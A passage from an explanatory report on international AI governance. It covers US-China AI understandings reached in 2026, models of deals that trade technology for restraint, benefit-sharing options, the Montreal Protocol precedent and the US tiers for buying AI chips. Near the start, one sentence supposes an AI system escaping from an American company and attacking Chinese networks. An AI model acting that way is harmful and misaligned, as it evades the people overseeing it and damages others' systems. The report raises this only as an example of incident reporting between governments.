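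| Shenzhen, November | Support for "minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | More coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI that surpasses people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text still refers to AI.

Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, the United States could report it through the channel but would have no clear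 duty to do so.

The November understandings are even vaguer. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent is the source for the military understanding, and he described it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither version makes clear whether a person would have to make the decision or only approve it. China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the guardrails nor military AI. According to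 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

In a narrower precedent, Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire supports that agreement but doubts that the two countries would give up the advantages of AI in any other military activity.

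None of the AI results from 2026 is legally binding. They appear in each government's own summaries and in officials' remarks, not in a signed and ratified treaty. Lonergan describes the September measures as voluntary, with no system for verification or enforcement. The measures also leave the balance of AI power unchanged, which probably made them easier to agree on because neither government had to choose between a freeze and equal caps.

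The results also give the two countries no special right over other states, such as a veto or an exemption. But the incident channel gives them a practical privilege, because they may learn of a dangerous event before the other countries it threatens. Those countries have no say in what counts as an incident, and neither government has promised to warn them.

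## What the other states would be offered

An AI agreement that gave special rights to the United States and China would need to offer other states a reason to join. The usual suggestion is a side payment, either in money or in access to advanced AI models or computing power. That could make the agreement worthwhile for other states when they sign. But the United States and China could later withdraw most of what they had offered, so it is less certain that the others would keep benefiting or complying.

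### Technology in return for restraint

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a regime called NPT+. A few states would have the most advanced AI and would agree on how to use it. The others would do without the technology and receive compensation, which could include access to the models over the internet. States that got too little would try to weaken the regime, and the powerful states would have a reason to stop providing compensation. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a division of the world into haves and have-nots is probably unavoidable.

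Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, work out mathematically when such a deal would hold. Their model has two players, a leader and a laggard, and the leader starts with more AI knowledge. Each period goes as follows:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1 unit.
2. A player that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both players.
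3. Any discovery may turn out to be the one that produces transformative AI. If so, the race ends. The winner gains in every later period and the loser pays a cost.
4. If the race continues, the leader decides how much knowledge to give the laggard.

Ordinary discoveries also bring immediate benefits. The players split equally the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. If each discovery is worth 1 and the leader has 12, including all 10 of the laggard's, the leader gets 5 + 2 = 7 and the laggard gets 5.

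Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays at two. After the next discovery, the leader gets 5.5 + 2 = 7.5 and the laggard gets 5.5. The leader would have got 8 by sharing nothing, so it gives up half a unit under the deal. In return, it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and it no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research. If either side breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and they go back to competing.

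Whether both sides keep the deal depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one example that Stafford and Trager calculate, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. A laggard that is three behind poses so little threat that the leader stops sharing. The deal holds only when the gap is two. It also depends on how bad losing the race would be. When they made losing a quarter as bad, the leader had too little to fear from a race and would not share at any gap.

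Other assumptions give simpler results. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid. If they are worth a great deal, both players race however large the gap is. A leader may still pay a distant laggard to stay out if accidents are harmful enough.

A leader would often have no reason to offer anything in return for restraint to most countries, such as Brazil and Kenya, because they are so far from building transformative AI. A leader would have reason to make China an offer because China is close to building it, but China might refuse for the same reason. The deal also does not slow the leader down, since the leader keeps doing research until it succeeds. The deal therefore reduces the number of competitors but does little for an agreement meant to limit what the frontier states build.

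Sharing could even speed up a race. The deal keeps the gap constant, but real technology transfers might let a laggard catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard avoids using risky technology until it draws level with the leader, if it is fairly weak or the two are only moderately hostile. In those cases, help that closed the gap could cause the risk it was meant to prevent.

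Cash would avoid that problem, but while the laggard does no research, the gap grows and its threat to start racing again becomes less believable, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will not stop racing. According to Stafford and Trager, cash deals fail for this reason when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. In some other cases, cash works where sharing technology does not.

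The two sides do not need to observe each other perfectly. The leader could hand over one discovery on fixed dates, for example, so the laggard would not have to know how many the leader had made. But an unlucky leader might have nothing new to hand over, and the laggard could not tell this from cheating.

A promise to share is easier to get before anyone knows who will have to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models companies that agree in advance to share the winner's profits. While no company is clearly ahead, such a promise can in theory make the competition completely safe and leave every company better off. Among states, however, some are probably already clearly ahead.

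### Access, computing power or money

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (December 2025) that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing AI's benefits. Many ideas for such mechanisms exist, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three groups.

**Access to models** is probably the simplest to offer, because the models already exist. Governments could subsidise it, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. But cheaper subscriptions would not help the people without a reliable internet connection, who make up about a third of the world's population.

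**Resources for building AI** include chips, cloud computing, data and training for engineers. Several governments could pay for a shared computing centre, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. But computing power is of limited use without skilled people, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

**Money** is the most flexible offer because recipients can spend it on anything. It could come from taxes on AI companies, from the companies' own pledges, or from a public fund that bought their shares and distributed the dividends. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

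| Offer | What the provider could withdraw | What the recipient would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | All access, immediately | Anything it had already made with the model |
| Cloud computing | All access, immediately | Models it had already trained and saved elsewhere |
| Chips | Replacements and technical support | The chips, until they became outdated |
| Open-weight models | Later versions | The downloaded model |
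| Training for engineers | Future courses | The skills, unless the engineers emigrated |
| Yearly payments | Future payments | Money already received |

Offers that are safer for the provider tend to leave the recipient less secure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, but it can also cut off a whole country. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state might come to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services, then have to accept new demands to keep its access.

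In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban included foreigners living in the United States, and the company disabled the models for everyone. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected, and says that the French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. The government lifted the ban about three weeks later, according to DW. It had also asked OpenAI to offer its newest model only to vetted partners.

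The United States had not promised these countries access, so it broke no agreement. A treaty could include such a promise, but the American government would probably insist on an exception for national security, which was its reason for the June order. By September the European Union (EU) was working on its own arrangements to test models before release and give trusted partners access, according to Axios (2026).

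### The Montreal Protocol's temporary exemption

The 1987 Montreal Protocol also treated its members unequally, but it gave the exemption to the weaker states and set a date for it to end. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-destroying chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years.

That was not enough for China and India, which stayed out at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for poorer ones to switch to safer chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for this purpose. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

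The delay followed a timetable. Industrial countries had to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of the chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. Both groups could ask for small exceptions for uses such as asthma inhalers.

The donors cannot easily use the money to make new demands, because seven developing and seven industrial countries run the fund. If they have to vote, a decision needs two-thirds overall and a majority of each group. A developing country that cannot meet its targets because the promised help has not arrived can report this. The other members may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

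The compliance record is very good. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and countries have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol controls. Almost all developing countries met the 2010 deadline. The most serious known breach came after that deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government took action.

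Money was only part of the reason for this success. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and companies had developed substitutes for the chemicals, so a poor country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. A country that gave up training advanced AI would have no substitute of its own and would have to use someone else's models.

Compensating countries for giving up AI would also cost more than the ozone fund, whose budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that the computing power for a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027.

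An AI agreement modeled exactly on the Montreal Protocol would make the United States and China stop first, while other countries kept developing AI for another ten years under a timetable. The frontier states would be unlikely to agree, because the others could catch up. Even so, the protocol is good evidence for part of the fourth premise, that states will accept unequal terms, and mostly comply with them, if they receive real help and can see when the inequality will end.

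### Three tiers of chip buyers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three tiers for buying advanced American AI chips. The 18 close allies in the top tier could buy without restrictions. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*, these included Ireland and nine other EU members, which left out the other 17. The bottom tier included China and Russia, which already could not buy the chips. The rule restricted sales to more than 120 countries, according to Eunews.

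Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the limits for the middle tier. A company could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies could exceed these limits if they met strict security standards, but could not put more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

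These limits would have left most countries room for a lot of commercial use, though India would probably have reached its cap quickly. Many governments objected anyway. India and Israel complained that they were not in the top tier. The Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). The European industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) pointed out that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

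Latvia has fewer than two million people and was unlikely to need more than 50,000 of these chips by 2027. Its government seems to have cared more about its rank, and how that might affect investment, than about the cap.

The European Commission also objected. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen repeated the phrase in June 2026, after the order against Anthropic's models, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

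These protests were mostly about who belonged in the top tier. The Baltic ministers asked the United States to address their countries' exclusion, not to abolish the tiers. A lower-ranked ally may therefore be willing to accept an unequal agreement if it can move up. The rule did not mention this possibility, and the Carnegie Endowment recommended adding it, partly so that developing countries would not think their exclusion was permanent.

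The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also cited the rule's burden on American companies. Those companies had lobbied hard against the restrictions, so the diplomatic complaints may not have been decisive.

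The rule is an imperfect test of how states would react to a treaty. The United States imposed it without negotiating and offered the middle tier little beyond part of the access it already had. Lower-ranked states might react better if they had helped write the terms and received something new.

### What other governments want

Governments outside the two frontier states mostly ask for more access to AI and a say in its rules. An offer to compensate them for not building AI does not match those requests well.

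**India** has pressed for access to AI at the international AI summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance should include making AI available to everyone, especially in developing countries, and called for open-source systems. India hosted the next summit a year later. It also refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called "nuclear apartheid", and later got much of what it wanted.

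When Brazil hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. The group's leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance.

At a meeting in Rwanda in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, with public, private and charitable money. That is about sixty times the ozone fund's current three-year budget, and the money would help African countries build AI rather than pay them to stop.

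Middle powers such as Canada worry about depending on either frontier state. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies.

The widest forum for these demands is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel, and scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every UN member can take part, but the dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot make binding rules. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

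China has been more welcoming to these countries, at least in its diplomacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China would gain influence from leading such a body, and its companies could gain customers.

Competition between the United States and China, the two frontier states, could improve the offers to everyone else. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that this rivalry already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. An agreement between the two might weaken that competition, so other states could lose bargaining power just as they were asked to join.

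Britain's proposed Manchester Compact does not appear to rank states. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November 2026 that Britain would seek the agreement when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union as well as both frontier states, but most countries have no seat of their own. Only the part on beneficial use seems likely to include the access that many of these countries want.

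### The cost of refusing

A country that turns down an AI agreement can still download an open-weight model. Raschka estimates that the best of these are only about three months behind the closed ones. For many purposes, a government that lost access to American models would lose a few months of progress, as long as companies kept publishing new open-weight ones.

Open-weight models let other states refuse an agreement without losing much, but this may be true mainly while China stays out of it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a treaty that limited what China could train would probably also reduce what its companies could publish. Other countries would keep the models they had downloaded, but those would gradually become outdated.

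Countries also need chips to run the models, and proposals like Belfield's would restrict chip sales to states that complied with the rules. Suppose the newest models are worth 10 a year to a country, an open-weight model is worth 8, and the treaty's restrictions would reduce the country's benefit by 3. Joining gives the country 10 − 3 = 7, so it refuses. If the members then cut off its supply of chips, the open-weight model might be worth only 4, because the country can run it for far fewer people. The country now joins, which leaves it 3 better off than refusing again but 1 worse off than before the cutoff.

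Dennis and colleagues write that benefit sharing could become coercive if, for example, frontier states introduced new trade controls and then offered to ease them as if this were a benefit. Such controls could also backfire. The Carnegie Endowment warns that countries without reliable access to American chips would have a strong incentive to help China's chip industry.

Reluctant members could weaken an agreement without building any advanced AI. Malaysia and Thailand, for example, could easily keep a limit on the largest training runs, because neither has companies that train such models. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that both have become centres for smuggling chips to China. The frontier states would need Malaysian and Thai customs officers and police to stop this trade, and a government that resented the agreement could give the work a low priority.
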